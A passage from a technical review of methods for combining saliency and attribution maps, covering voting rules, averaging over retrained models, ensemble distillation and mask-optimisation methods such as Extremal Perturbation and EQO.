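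### What the votes are supposed to estimate

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) studies voting as a way to estimate a correct ranking, rather than as a compromise between people who want different things. In this view, which goes back to Condorcet in the 18th century, each vote is a noisy observation of the correct ranking, and the voting rule should return the ranking that makes the observed votes most probable.

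Xu and colleagues adopt this view and state two assumptions. The first is that each map's ranking is independent of the others, given the true ranking. The second is a noise model in which a ranking's probability falls exponentially with its distance from the true ranking $\pi^*$:

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-\theta\, d(\pi,\,\pi^*)}$$

Here $d$ is a distance between rankings, $\theta$ sets how tightly the maps cluster around the truth, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With independent votes the probabilities multiply, so the logarithm of the probability of all $J$ rankings is

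$$-\theta\sum_{j=1}^{J} d(\pi_j, \pi^*) - J\ln Z$$

For the usual distances, $Z$ does not depend on the true ranking, so the most likely true ranking is the one with the smallest total distance to the votes.

The resulting rule depends on the distance. The Kendall tau distance gives Kemeny-Young. The sum of squared rank differences gives Borda, as *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance* (2022) shows. Xu and colleagues mention the sum of absolute rank differences as their example. For that distance, the best ranking comes from matching patches to positions so that the total difference is smallest, which is not one of their four rules.

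RRF and Schulze have weaker connections to the model. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that every rule that gives points by position, as RRF does, is the maximum-likelihood rule for some noise model, though not necessarily a realistic one. They also proved that under any maximum-likelihood rule for independent votes, if two groups of voters separately produce the same outcome, the combined group must produce it too. The Schulze method can violate this condition, so it is not the maximum-likelihood rule for any noise model with independent votes. Xu and colleagues nevertheless list it among the theoretically grounded methods.

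Independence is essential to this theory. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that without it, every voting rule is the maximum-likelihood rule for some noise model, so that property would give no reason to prefer one rule over another.

The main tests mask the top 20 patches all at once, so the order within the top 20 doesn't matter. Kemeny-Young is the best estimate of the complete ranking under the Kendall tau model, but its top 20 need not be the best estimate of the true top 20. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, proved that Borda gives the best top set when the noise is high enough to make votes very close to random. Borda also did best in their simulations with ten voters and ten alternatives, where each underlying comparison of two alternatives was right with probability 0.55.

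### Filtering the voters

Nobody knows the true ranking, so nobody can measure distances from it directly. Xu and colleagues use the result of the vote in its place:

1. Take the top $n$ attribution methods and combine their rankings with one of the voting rules.
2. For each image, measure the distance from each method's ranking to the combined ranking.
3. Compare the distribution of these distances with the assumed exponential distribution, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test is based on the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.
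4. Keep the smallest $n$ for which the distances fit.

They don't specify how they ranked the methods to find the top $n$.

The table gives Xu and colleagues' results for ResNet-18. They define fidelity as the loss of accuracy when the top 20 patches are replaced with the dataset's mean value, and consistency as the share of predictions that change, but they mark lower values as better for both. Masking the right patches should reduce accuracy and change predictions as much as possible, so lower values are better only if the figures are the accuracy that remains and the share of predictions that stay the same.

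| Explanation | ImageNet fidelity | ImageNet consistency | DermaMNIST fidelity | DermaMNIST consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda, all ten methods | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Borda, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| RRF, all ten methods | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| RRF, filtered | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
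| Schulze, all ten methods | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Schulze, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Kemeny-Young, all ten methods | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Kemeny-Young, filtered | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

On ImageNet fidelity, every unfiltered vote did worse than the best single method and every filtered vote did better, by 0.02 to 0.04. If the test used all 50,000 images in the ImageNet set, the standard error of each figure is about 0.002, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

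On consistency, the filtered votes scored 0.37 to 0.43, worse than the best single method's 0.34, so on this measure a user who knew the best method should have used it alone. Filtering also made Kemeny-Young slightly worse. However, the best method may differ between columns, and a user wouldn't normally know which it was.

On DermaMNIST, the skin-lesion dataset, the filtered votes did better than the best single method on both measures. Two unfiltered votes, Borda and Kemeny-Young, also did slightly better than it on fidelity. With 2,005 test images, the standard error is about 0.011, so a difference of 0.01 on this dataset could easily be due to chance.

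Voting gave no consistent gain on other measures. When Xu and colleagues instead masked every patch except the top ones, the best single method and all the filtered votes had the same ImageNet fidelity, 0.62. They also measured how much fidelity changed when they added noise to the image before computing the explanation; a smaller change is better. With salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), the change on ImageNet was 0.332 for the best single method and 0.297 to 0.313 for the filtered votes. On DermaMNIST the single method was clearly better, at 0.033 against 0.066 to 0.099. This noise test is a weaker check than average sensitivity, because an explanation could switch to quite different patches without any change in fidelity.

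### Whether the noise model explains the gain

Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fit between the maps and the noise model. But their test measures the maps' distance from the combined ranking, which is already close to them because it was built from them. Two nearly identical maps will both be close to their combined ranking, even if both are wrong. A good fit could therefore mean that the methods agree with one another without being close to the true ranking.

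The shape of the distribution is another problem. In the noise model, a ranking is less likely the further it is from the truth, but there are more rankings at moderate distances than at very short ones. With three patches, one ranking has a Kendall tau distance of 0 from the truth, two have a distance of 1, two a distance of 2 and one a distance of 3. If each extra disagreement multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.8, the four distances occur with probabilities 0.23, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.12, so the most common distance is 1.

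The effect is much stronger with more patches. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, 2024) gives a formula for the average distance in this model. For 20 patches and the same factor of 0.8, the average is about 50 disagreements out of a possible 190, with a standard deviation of about 12, so very few rankings are close to the truth. An ordinary exponential distribution peaks at zero and has a standard deviation equal to its mean. If the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compared the distances with an exponential distribution, maps that followed the noise model exactly would fail. The standard form of the test also assumes a reference distribution fixed in advance, but here the combined ranking, and presumably $\theta$, come from the same data.

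A simpler explanation is that filtering removes weak methods. It always keeps the top $n$, and it keeps as few as the test allows. Mahlau and Nolde had already found that adding weak base methods lowered an aggregate's score. A simulation in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2022) shows the same effect for votes with a known true ranking. It used Borda to combine rankings drawn from the noise model with completely random ones, and the result moved further from the true ranking as the share of random rankings grew.

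The ImageNet results fit this explanation well. The four rules' fidelity ranged from 0.35 to 0.39 before filtering but only from 0.30 to 0.32 afterwards, although the rules correspond to different noise models or, for Schulze, to none. The choice of methods to combine evidently mattered more than the choice of voting rule.

One could separate the two explanations by comparing a group of methods that passes the noise test with one that fails it, where the groups are the same size and their members are equally good individually. The group that passes should produce the better vote if the noise model matters, but the two votes should be about equally good if only the quality of the members matters. The methods should also be ranked on different images from those used for the final scores, because selecting methods on the test images would inflate the scores of the filtered votes.

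A plain average of only the methods that pass the filter would show whether voting adds anything once the weak methods are removed. The only average in the results includes all ten methods, so its 0.37 can be fairly compared with the unfiltered votes but not with the filtered ones. One could also give better methods more weight without any noise test. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* proposes a weighted combination of rankings that balances several quality measures, including faithfulness, stability and complexity.

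### Votes that are not independent

The ten maps in the main experiment all describe the same model, so they are not independent. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it matters little in practice. In a separate experiment, they split the training data into parts with no images in common, trained a model on each part and combined the models' explanations. They report no meaningful difference from combining the explanations of models trained on the same data. The paper gives only this conclusion, and the figures are in an online repository.

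Training the models on separate data removes only one source of dependence. The same attribution methods explain every model, so they can repeat the same errors. Guided backpropagation, for example, would still tend to follow edges if the training data changed. If most of the dependence comes from the methods, it would be present in both arms of the experiment, and comparing them could easily show no difference.

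Theory also gives a reason to worry more about dependence than about the exact noise model. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) proves that, with enough independent rankings, minimising the sum of absolute rank differences recovers the true ranking even if the noise follows another distance from the same family. More votes can therefore make up for a wrong distance, but they don't help if they repeat the same errors. In the five-map example, if the three maps favouring A come from almost identical methods, counting them as one vote leaves B ahead of A by two votes to one. Kemeny-Young and Schulze would then put B first.

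## Averaging over retrained models

Most of the aggregates so far combined maps that several methods produced for one model. One can also train the model several times with the same recipe, apply a single method to each resulting model, and average the maps. Retrained models usually have almost the same accuracy, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one model's map to another's, even when the maps conflict.

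### How much maps change after retraining

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) measured this variation on seven datasets. Five were tables of features: two on credit risk, one on income, one of brain recordings and one on doses of the drug warfarin. The other two were sets of images, one of clothing and one of colorectal cancer tissue. They trained 500 models for each table and 200 for each image dataset, changing only the random seed. They also trained sets of models that differed only in which single example was missing from the training data.

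The maps were plain gradients. For each table, Black and colleagues drew 24 models and compared the maps from all 276 pairs on every test input. As a baseline, they also compared one model's maps for different inputs.

| Dataset | Top-5 overlap: same input, different models | Top-5 overlap: different inputs, same model | Rank correlation: same input, different models | Rank correlation: different inputs, same model |
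|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Seizure | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Warfarin | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Adult (income) | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

On German Credit, two models shared on average only 1.35 of their five most important features for the same applicant. On the brain recordings, two models' maps of the same recording differed about as much as one model's maps of two unrelated recordings. Leaving out one training example changed the maps less, but top-5 overlap was still only 0.49 on German Credit and 0.25 on the brain recordings.

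Changing the model altered the saliency maps more than changing the image did on the clothing dataset, but less on the tissue dataset. Similarity was measured by structural similarity, which compares local patterns instead of single pixels. For clothing, it was 0.25 between two models' maps of the same image and 0.50 between one model's maps of different images. For tissue, the figures were 0.82 and 0.18. The tissue networks all started from the same ImageNet-trained weights, which probably explains much of their agreement.

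Models can differ in this way even when they always predict the same label. Black and colleagues proved that for any two-class model, another model exists that gives every input the same label but has completely different gradients except very close to the decision boundary. For example, suppose inputs have two features, $a$ and $b$, between −1 and 1, and the predicted class is positive when the output is above zero. One model outputs $a$. Another outputs $b + 2$ when $a$ is positive and $b - 2$ when $a$ is negative. Their labels always match, but the first has the gradient (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1). The proof replaces the jump at $a = 0$ with a steep ramp. The theorem applies only to labels. Two models that gave the same *score* to every possible input would have the same gradients, so the variation in the table reflects differences between the functions the models learned.

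Larger image networks and more elaborate methods show the same problem. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 networks of each of several designs. For every image they computed the mean map $\mu$ over the networks and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and from these a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

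A ratio below 1 means a typical map's deviation from the mean is larger than the mean map. The ratio also gives a rough estimate of how similar two networks' maps are. The expected dot product of two independent maps is $\|\mu\|^2$, and the expected squared length of each is $\|\mu\|^2 + \|\sigma\|^2$, so their cosine similarity is about $\text{SNR}^2/(1+\text{SNR}^2)$. The table lists the similarities estimated from the ratios for ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

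| Method | SNR | Implied similarity of two networks' maps |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.386 | 0.13 |
| Gradient | 0.589 | 0.26 |
| DeepLift | 0.650 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad (on Integrated Gradients) | 0.681 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.695 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.171 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.363 | 0.85 |

SmoothGrad did no better here than Integrated Gradients alone. It averages out fluctuations around one image in one network, which are a different source of noise from training. Only Grad-CAM had a ratio above 1. Part of its lead may come from the measure. Grad-CAM normally discards negative values, and any positive background shared by the maps counts as signal even if the maps highlight different places.

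Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method which closely tracks the features each network uses may also reveal more of the differences between networks, so a low ratio doesn't make SHAP a bad method. When they looked at the maps in sequence, some of the variation seemed to come from networks focusing on different features of the same object. For one picture of a golf ball, two networks' gradients highlighted areas that barely overlapped.

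Most of this noise remained when Woerl and colleagues gave every ResNet18 the same initial weights and varied only the random choices made during training. The ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830, which means that noise fell from about 67% to about 59% of a map's expected squared length. In tests on small networks, wider layers made maps more consistent, while extra layers and nonlinear steps made them less so.

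### How agreement grows with the number of models

Black and colleagues combined 5, 10, 15 or 20 models by averaging their gradients for the class that most of the models predicted. On average across datasets, this doubled the agreement between maps on key measures. They also report that similarity rose linearly with the number of models, but a short derivation suggests that the relationship is not linear.

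Standardise every map so that its scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that the maps of any two models have correlation $r$. Now average $n$ maps to make one ensemble and $n$ maps from other models to make a second. The covariance between the two averages is the mean of $n^2$ covariances between single maps, all equal to $r$. The variance of each average comes from $n$ variances of 1 and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r$:

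$$\text{Var} = \frac{n + n(n-1)r}{n^2} = \frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the two ensembles' maps:

$$R_n = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions. With $r = 0.2$ and $n = 15$, it gives $3/3.8 \approx 0.79$.

| Correlation between single maps | 5 models | 10 models | 15 models | 20 models |
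|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The curve rises quickly and then flattens. At $r = 0.2$, going from one model to five adds 0.36, while going from 15 to 20 adds only 0.04. Linear interpolation between 0.2 at one model and 0.79 at fifteen would give 0.37 at five models, whereas the formula gives 0.56.

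On German Credit, single maps had a Pearson correlation of 0.28, from which the formula predicts 0.66 with five models, 0.85 with fifteen and 0.89 with twenty. Black and colleagues plotted rank correlations, which needn't follow the formula exactly. A few models with unusually steep gradients could also dominate an unstandardised average and slow the rise. Inputs differ in $r$ too, but an average of curves that all flatten must also flatten. "Linearly" is therefore probably a loose description of a steady rise over a few ensemble sizes. Extrapolating a linear trend would overstate the benefit of adding more models.

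Woerl and colleagues describe the same effect as a gain in signal-to-noise ratio. Averaging $n$ independent maps leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio rises about 5.5-fold with 30 networks and 7-fold with 50. Putting the higher ratio into the expression for cosine similarity gives the formula for $R_n$. They note that averaging brings every ratio in their tests well above 1. Agreement between averaged maps can still be modest. The lowest ratio, 0.252 for SHAP on CIFAR-10 with VGG19, rises to 1.38 with 30 networks, and two such averages would have a similarity of only about 0.66.

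One can also solve the formula for the number of models needed to reach a chosen agreement $R$:

$$n = \frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}$$

An agreement of 0.9 takes 9 models if $r = 0.5$ but 36 if $r = 0.2$, so averaging requires more models when the maps from individual models agree less.

Black and colleagues also tested "selective" ensembles, which abstain when the models' vote is too close, as judged by a two-sided binomial test at the 5% level. An ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of $2 \times 0.5^5 = 0.0625$. With ten models and two classes, at least nine must agree for the ensemble to make a prediction. No two selective ensembles gave conflicting predictions on any test input that both classified. Ensembles of ten abstained on 3 to 6% of inputs in six of the datasets and on 29% in German Credit.

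Abstaining also raised the average similarity of the maps, most clearly on German Credit. Some of this gain comes from leaving out difficult inputs, and the maps for the remaining inputs are the same as in an ordinary ensemble. People who receive no prediction also receive no explanation, but telling them the models disagreed may be more honest than giving them an averaged map.

### Truth and shared error have the same effect

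The formula uses only the correlation between maps, so it applies equally when the maps share an error. Suppose each map is the sum of three unrelated parts: the truth, an error shared by all the models, and noise that differs between training runs. The truth and the shared error both raise $r$, and averaging reduces only the noise. The table gives three cases with the same $r$.

| Variance from truth | Variance from shared error | Variance from noise | Correlation of single maps | Correlation of two 15-model averages | Correlation of an average with the truth |
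|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0 |

Retraining the models and comparing the averages would show the same agreement in all three cases. In the second case, adding more models could never raise the correlation with the truth above 0.71.

Retrained models can share errors from many sources, including the attribution method, the network design and the training data. Guided backpropagation is an extreme case, because its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. Its maps would therefore agree well across retrained models but provide little information about any of them. The tissue networks that Black and colleagues trained share their starting weights, so averaging over them would keep any error that comes from those weights.

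What counts as an error also depends on what the map is meant to explain. In the X-ray example, an average map that highlights the plaster cast accurately shows what the networks rely on, but it is misleading as a guide to fractures.

### Getting agreement from fewer trained models

Training dozens of networks takes a lot of computation, so Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, looked for ways to get similar agreement from a few. They trained 1,000 small networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the initial weights. For each ensemble size, they formed 50 ensembles with no shared networks and compared all 1,225 pairs.

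One of their methods adds random noise to the weights or biases of a layer and averages over the perturbed copies. This resembles SmoothGrad, and for noise in the first layer's biases the connection is exact. If the first layer computes $Wx + b$, then

$$W(x+\delta) + b = Wx + (b + W\delta)$$

so adding noise $\delta$ to the input is the same as adding noise $W\delta$ to the biases. Bias noise is more general because it need not correspond to any change in the input. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans, 20 perturbations of the first layer's biases raised agreement between single models' top five gradient features from about 0.62 to 0.74, with almost no change in accuracy. Perturbing later layers never helped significantly.

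The other method connects two trained networks by a curve through the space of possible weights:

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,\omega_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2\,\omega_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Here $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the weights of the two networks. Training sets the bend $\theta$ so that networks along the whole curve perform well, and the ensemble averages over points on it. A combined version also perturbs the networks along the curve.

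The table compares these approaches, using four trained models per ensemble and SmoothGrad as the attribution method. "Sign agreement" is the share of the top five features that both maps include with the same sign. "Full match" is the chance that all five features and their signs are the same.

| Dataset (number of features) | Sign agreement: single model | Plain ensemble | Combined method | Full match: single model | Plain ensemble | Combined method |
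|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (23) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| German Credit (70) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Default Credit (90) | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Adult (6) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Give Me Some Credit (10) | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The combined method was best on all five datasets here, but not always with other attribution methods. With DeepSHAP on German Credit, connecting the networks gave a sign agreement of 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the plain ensemble and 0.81 for the combined method. The largest reduction in trained models was for gradient maps on HELOC, where the combined method needed two models to reach a full-match rate of about 40% and a plain ensemble needed 12.

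Even with these improvements, two four-model ensembles would usually give an applicant in German Credit or Default Credit different sets of five reasons. Full match is a strict test, though, because swapping the fifth and sixth features is enough to fail it. Agreement is much easier on the two datasets with few features. On Adult, which has six features, any two top-five lists share at least four.

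Higher agreement does not prove that an explanation is better. Ley and colleagues found that stronger noise could keep raising agreement after accuracy had begun to fall, so they limited the loss of accuracy to 1%. They trained the models without weight decay, dropout or random reordering of the data. The first two could have made the models more alike, while Woerl and colleagues' results suggest that reordering would have made them differ more. The number of models needed in ordinary practice may therefore differ. The perturbed copies also save only training time, because each one still has to process every input.

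### What the averaged map explains

For gradients, the average is an exact explanation of one particular model. If an ensemble's score is the mean of its members' logits (their scores before conversion to probabilities), then

$$\nabla\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j(x)\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla f_j(x)$$

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have the same property if every member uses the same reference. The property fails if one takes absolute values or rescales each map before averaging. It also fails for an ensemble that decides by majority vote, as Black and colleagues' ensembles do. The winning class doesn't change gradually with the input, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Black and colleagues' averaged maps describe the members' mean score for the winning class instead of the vote.

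An exact explanation of the ensemble may not fit any of its members. Take two models that compute $2x_1$ and $2x_2$:

| Model | Map | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $2x_2$ | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average of the two | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The averaged map correctly describes the averaged model, which uses both features equally, but each original model uses only one of them. An ensemble whose members all compute $x_1 + x_2$ would have the same averaged map, so a reader can't tell from the map whether the members use the same features.

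Suppose the features describe a loan applicant and the bank uses only the first model. The applicant would conclude from the averaged map that improving either feature would help, but improving the second would do nothing. The applicant needs the map of the model that made the decision, even if another training run would have produced a different map. If the bank uses the whole ensemble instead, the applicant needs the averaged map.

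Scores of opposite sign can also cancel, as they do in an average over methods. Black and colleagues give the example of a German Credit applicant for whom retrained models made the same prediction but disagreed about whether some features counted for or against it. Publishing the standard deviation next to the mean would reveal such cases. A stricter alternative is to keep only the statements on which all well-performing models agree.

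Averaging makes more sense when the question is about the data. Woerl and colleagues consider a researcher who trains a network to predict how a tumour will respond to treatment and wants to learn which features of the tissue are informative. The network's random seed is irrelevant to that question. Averaging over seeds removes its influence, but the map still depends on the network design, the training settings and the attribution method. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both predict the outcome, the averaged map (1, 1) summarises the evidence better than either model's map.

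### Tests with known important features

Researchers can test whether averaging recovers the informative features if they create the outcome themselves. *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models* (Janizek, 2022) did this with 240 datasets meant to resemble problems in cancer research. The inputs were independent features, groups of correlated features, or real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The outcomes depended on a known set of features through one of four functions, from a simple sum to a rule that required two features to be high together. Each of the 12 combinations of input type and function had 20 datasets.

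The score measures how many of the true features appear going down a method's ranking, scaled so that a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Every method scored 1 when the features were independent and the outcome was a simple sum. With nonlinear outcomes, Shapley values from neural networks or boosted trees did better than the weights of a linear model. With real gene activity, where many features are strongly correlated, all the methods tended to do badly, and their scores varied widely between datasets.

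To test whether it helps to pick the most accurate model and explain that one, Janizek trained 20 linear models, 20 neural networks and 20 tree models on resampled versions of the same data. Across all 60 models, those with lower prediction error tended to recover the true features better, with correlations between error and recovery of −0.77 on one dataset and −0.82 on another. Within a single type, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.19, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy therefore helped to choose between types of model but not between models of the same type, although with only 20 of each type, the test could have missed a weak relationship.

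Across types of data and types of model, averaging raised the mean recovery score and reduced its variation. Janizek found that the gain didn't depend on the ensemble also being more accurate, and that it was larger than the gain from regularisation, which discourages a single model from becoming too complex. In one comparison, the cosine similarity between attributions from resampled data rose from 0.77 to 0.98. By the agreement formula, an increase of that size requires about 15 models. The recovery score would also have exposed an error shared by the models, which agreement alone would not.

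Averaging probably helps because different models use different stand-ins for the same feature. Suppose that one gene affects the outcome and ten others are closely but imperfectly correlated with it. If half of the models use the true gene and the rest each use one of the ten at random, a single model has a 50% chance of using the wrong gene, but the average gives the true gene 50% of the weight and each stand-in only 5%. If two genes always have the same level of activity, however, models will use each equally often, and averaging can't show which one matters.

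Janizek then applied the approach to real data on how well cancer drugs work together, covering more than 130 drug pairs and tumour cells from 285 patients. Boosted trees predicted best in 53 of 60 comparisons with other model types, so the final ensemble had 100 boosted-tree models, enough for the attributions to stop changing. The highest-ranked genes suggested that the cancer cells' stage of development strongly influences which drug pairs work well. Separate data from leukaemia cell lines supported this biological finding, with p-values of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.026 under three different null models. However, only the artificial outcomes allow a direct check of whether averaged attributions are more accurate than single ones.

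### Distilling an ensemble into one model

Models that predict gene regulation from DNA sequences raise similar questions. *Position* (2026) argues that research on these models relies too much on anecdotal evidence to evaluate interpretability methods. Tests with planted features, like Janizek's, would be one way to improve these evaluations.

Peter Koo's group at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory has tried to get the benefits of an ensemble without running all its members. Its method, DEGU, appears in Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation*. It works in three steps:

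1. Train several copies of a model from different random starting weights.
2. For each DNA sequence, record the mean of their predictions and how widely the predictions vary.
3. Train one new model, the student, to predict both numbers.

The student is a single model, so when it is deployed, its map describes the model that makes the predictions, which avoids the mismatch in the loan example. But its map may differ from the average of the original models' maps, because the student is trained to match their outputs, not their gradients. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every training example, a student that computes $2x_1$ matches the ensemble $x_1 + x_2$ on all of them, yet its map is (2, 0) instead of (1, 1). Students trained with different seeds may therefore still have different maps, and comparing several students would show how much the maps vary.

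The student's second output is useful for flagging predictions on which the original models disagreed, but it doesn't measure disagreement between their maps. For example, the models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ both output 2 at (1, 1), so the spread there is zero even though they rely on entirely different features. Ley and colleagues cite earlier work which found that uncertainty about predictions is not a reliable sign of conflicting explanations.

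Instead of averaging or distilling, one can carefully choose a single network. *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, a paper cited in the review *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026), takes this approach. The choice needs a criterion other than accuracy, which did not identify the best explanations among Janizek's models of the same type. Consistency is a reasonable candidate, but it must be tested separately against known features, because a network can be consistently wrong.

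## Optimising the insertion curve at several replacement levels

The earlier aggregates combine maps first and compute the insertion score afterwards. But the score depends only on the model, the image and the order of the pixels, so one can also search directly for the map that scores highest. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and Mcmillan, 2025) does this with Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO). Zhang and Mcmillan first posted the paper in September 2025 and have since changed several of its claims.

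The "ensemble" is five masks for one image and one model. The "quantiles" are replacement levels, and each mask reveals a different share of the image. The ensemble includes no other attribution methods or retrained models, so EQO's averaging neither resolves nor hides disagreements among methods or among retrained models.

EQO achieved the highest insertion scores in Zhang and Mcmillan's ImageNet tests, but partly by making the network reach its answer differently than it does on the original image. They therefore added a filter, ClipGrad, and call the combination Faithfulness-guided Ensemble Interpretation (FEI).

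### Earlier methods that optimise a mask

An early way to optimise a mask was to look for one that kept the class score high, with penalties for a large or ragged mask. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, objected that different penalty weights give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. Their own method, Extremal Perturbation, fixes the area instead. For each share $a$ of the image, it looks for the smooth mask of that area with the highest class score:

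$$m_a = \underset{m\,:\,\text{area}(m)=a}{\arg\max}\; f_c(m \otimes x)$$

Here $f_c$ is the score before conversion to a probability, and $m \otimes x$ is the image with everything outside the mask blurred. To control the area, the method sorts the mask's values and penalises any difference from a target list. With ten pixels and an area of 30%, the target is seven zeros followed by three ones. This penalty both sets the area and pushes each value towards 0 or 1.

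On 98.45% of ImageNet images, the class score rose or held steady as the mask area grew, until it matched the score of the full image. Fong and colleagues also summed masks of four sizes and blurred the sum to make a saliency map. In the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with labelled objects, this map scored 88.0% with VGG16, compared with 86.9% for RISE. With ResNet50, the map scored 88.9%, below Grad-CAM's 90.4%.

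They optimised each mask separately, so a small mask need not lie inside a larger one. This can be a problem for a ranking. Suppose an image has three regions, and the model gives these scores when only some of them are visible:

| Visible regions | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The best single region is A, but the best pair is B and C. If the third mask contains all three regions, each region appears in two of the three masks, so summing the masks ranks the regions equally. An insertion test requires a single order. Starting with A gives scores of 0.5 and 0.6 after one and two regions, while starting with B and then C gives 0.3 and 0.9. The second order has the higher total, so the map with the best insertion score ranks A last, even though A is the best single region.

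In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) gave every pixel and colour channel its own mask value, without smoothing. Their method, FGVis, had a deletion score of 0.064 on ResNet50, compared with the 0.108 that Petsiuk and colleagues had reported for RISE. The colour masks also suggested that VGG16 recognises school buses partly by their yellow. When Wagner and colleagues swapped the colour channels, the network still recognised 83.3% of minivans but only 8.3% of school buses, although they had few images of either.

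The drawback of such fine control is that an optimiser can create patterns that the network classifies as an object that isn't in the picture. Wagner and colleagues call this adversarial evidence. They tested for it on 1,000 ImageNet images by starting from plain grey and searching for a mask that would produce the class to which the network had assigned the lowest probability. The search succeeded for every image on all four networks. In one example, the network classified the explanation made from a picture of an agama lizard as a limousine with a probability of 1.

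Their defence prevents a neuron from responding more strongly to the masked image than it did to the original. With this restriction, the search succeeded on 0.2% of the images for VGG16 and on none for the other three networks. ClipGrad develops the same idea.

### Five masks and their average

EQO uses masks $m_q$ at the levels $q = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7$ and $0.9$. Each mask mixes the image $x$ with a reference $R$, a plain image of one randomly chosen colour:

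$$\tilde{x}_q = m_q \odot x + (1 - m_q) \odot R$$

In outline, the loss at each level is

$$\mathcal{L}_q = -f_c(\tilde{x}_q) + \beta\,P_q(m_q)$$

The first term rewards a high score for the target class. $P_q$ penalises a mask whose area departs from its target, so the mask for $q = 0.3$ has to reveal about 30% of the image. The weight $\beta$ is 0.1. The mask values vary continuously between 0 and 1 so that EQO can lower the loss by gradient descent, with 100 steps per level.

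The masks must also be nested, which means that a pixel revealed at one level stays revealed at all higher levels:

$$m_{0.1} \le m_{0.3} \le m_{0.5} \le m_{0.7} \le m_{0.9}$$

Gradient steps can break such constraints, so a projection step adjusts the masks to satisfy them again. For example, a pixel with a value of 0.6 in the 10% mask and 0.4 in the 30% mask violates the ordering constraint, so the projection has to lower the first value, raise the second, or both.

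The final map is the mean of the five masks:

$$A = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{q} m_q$$

If every mask value were exactly 0 or 1, the map would have six possible values.

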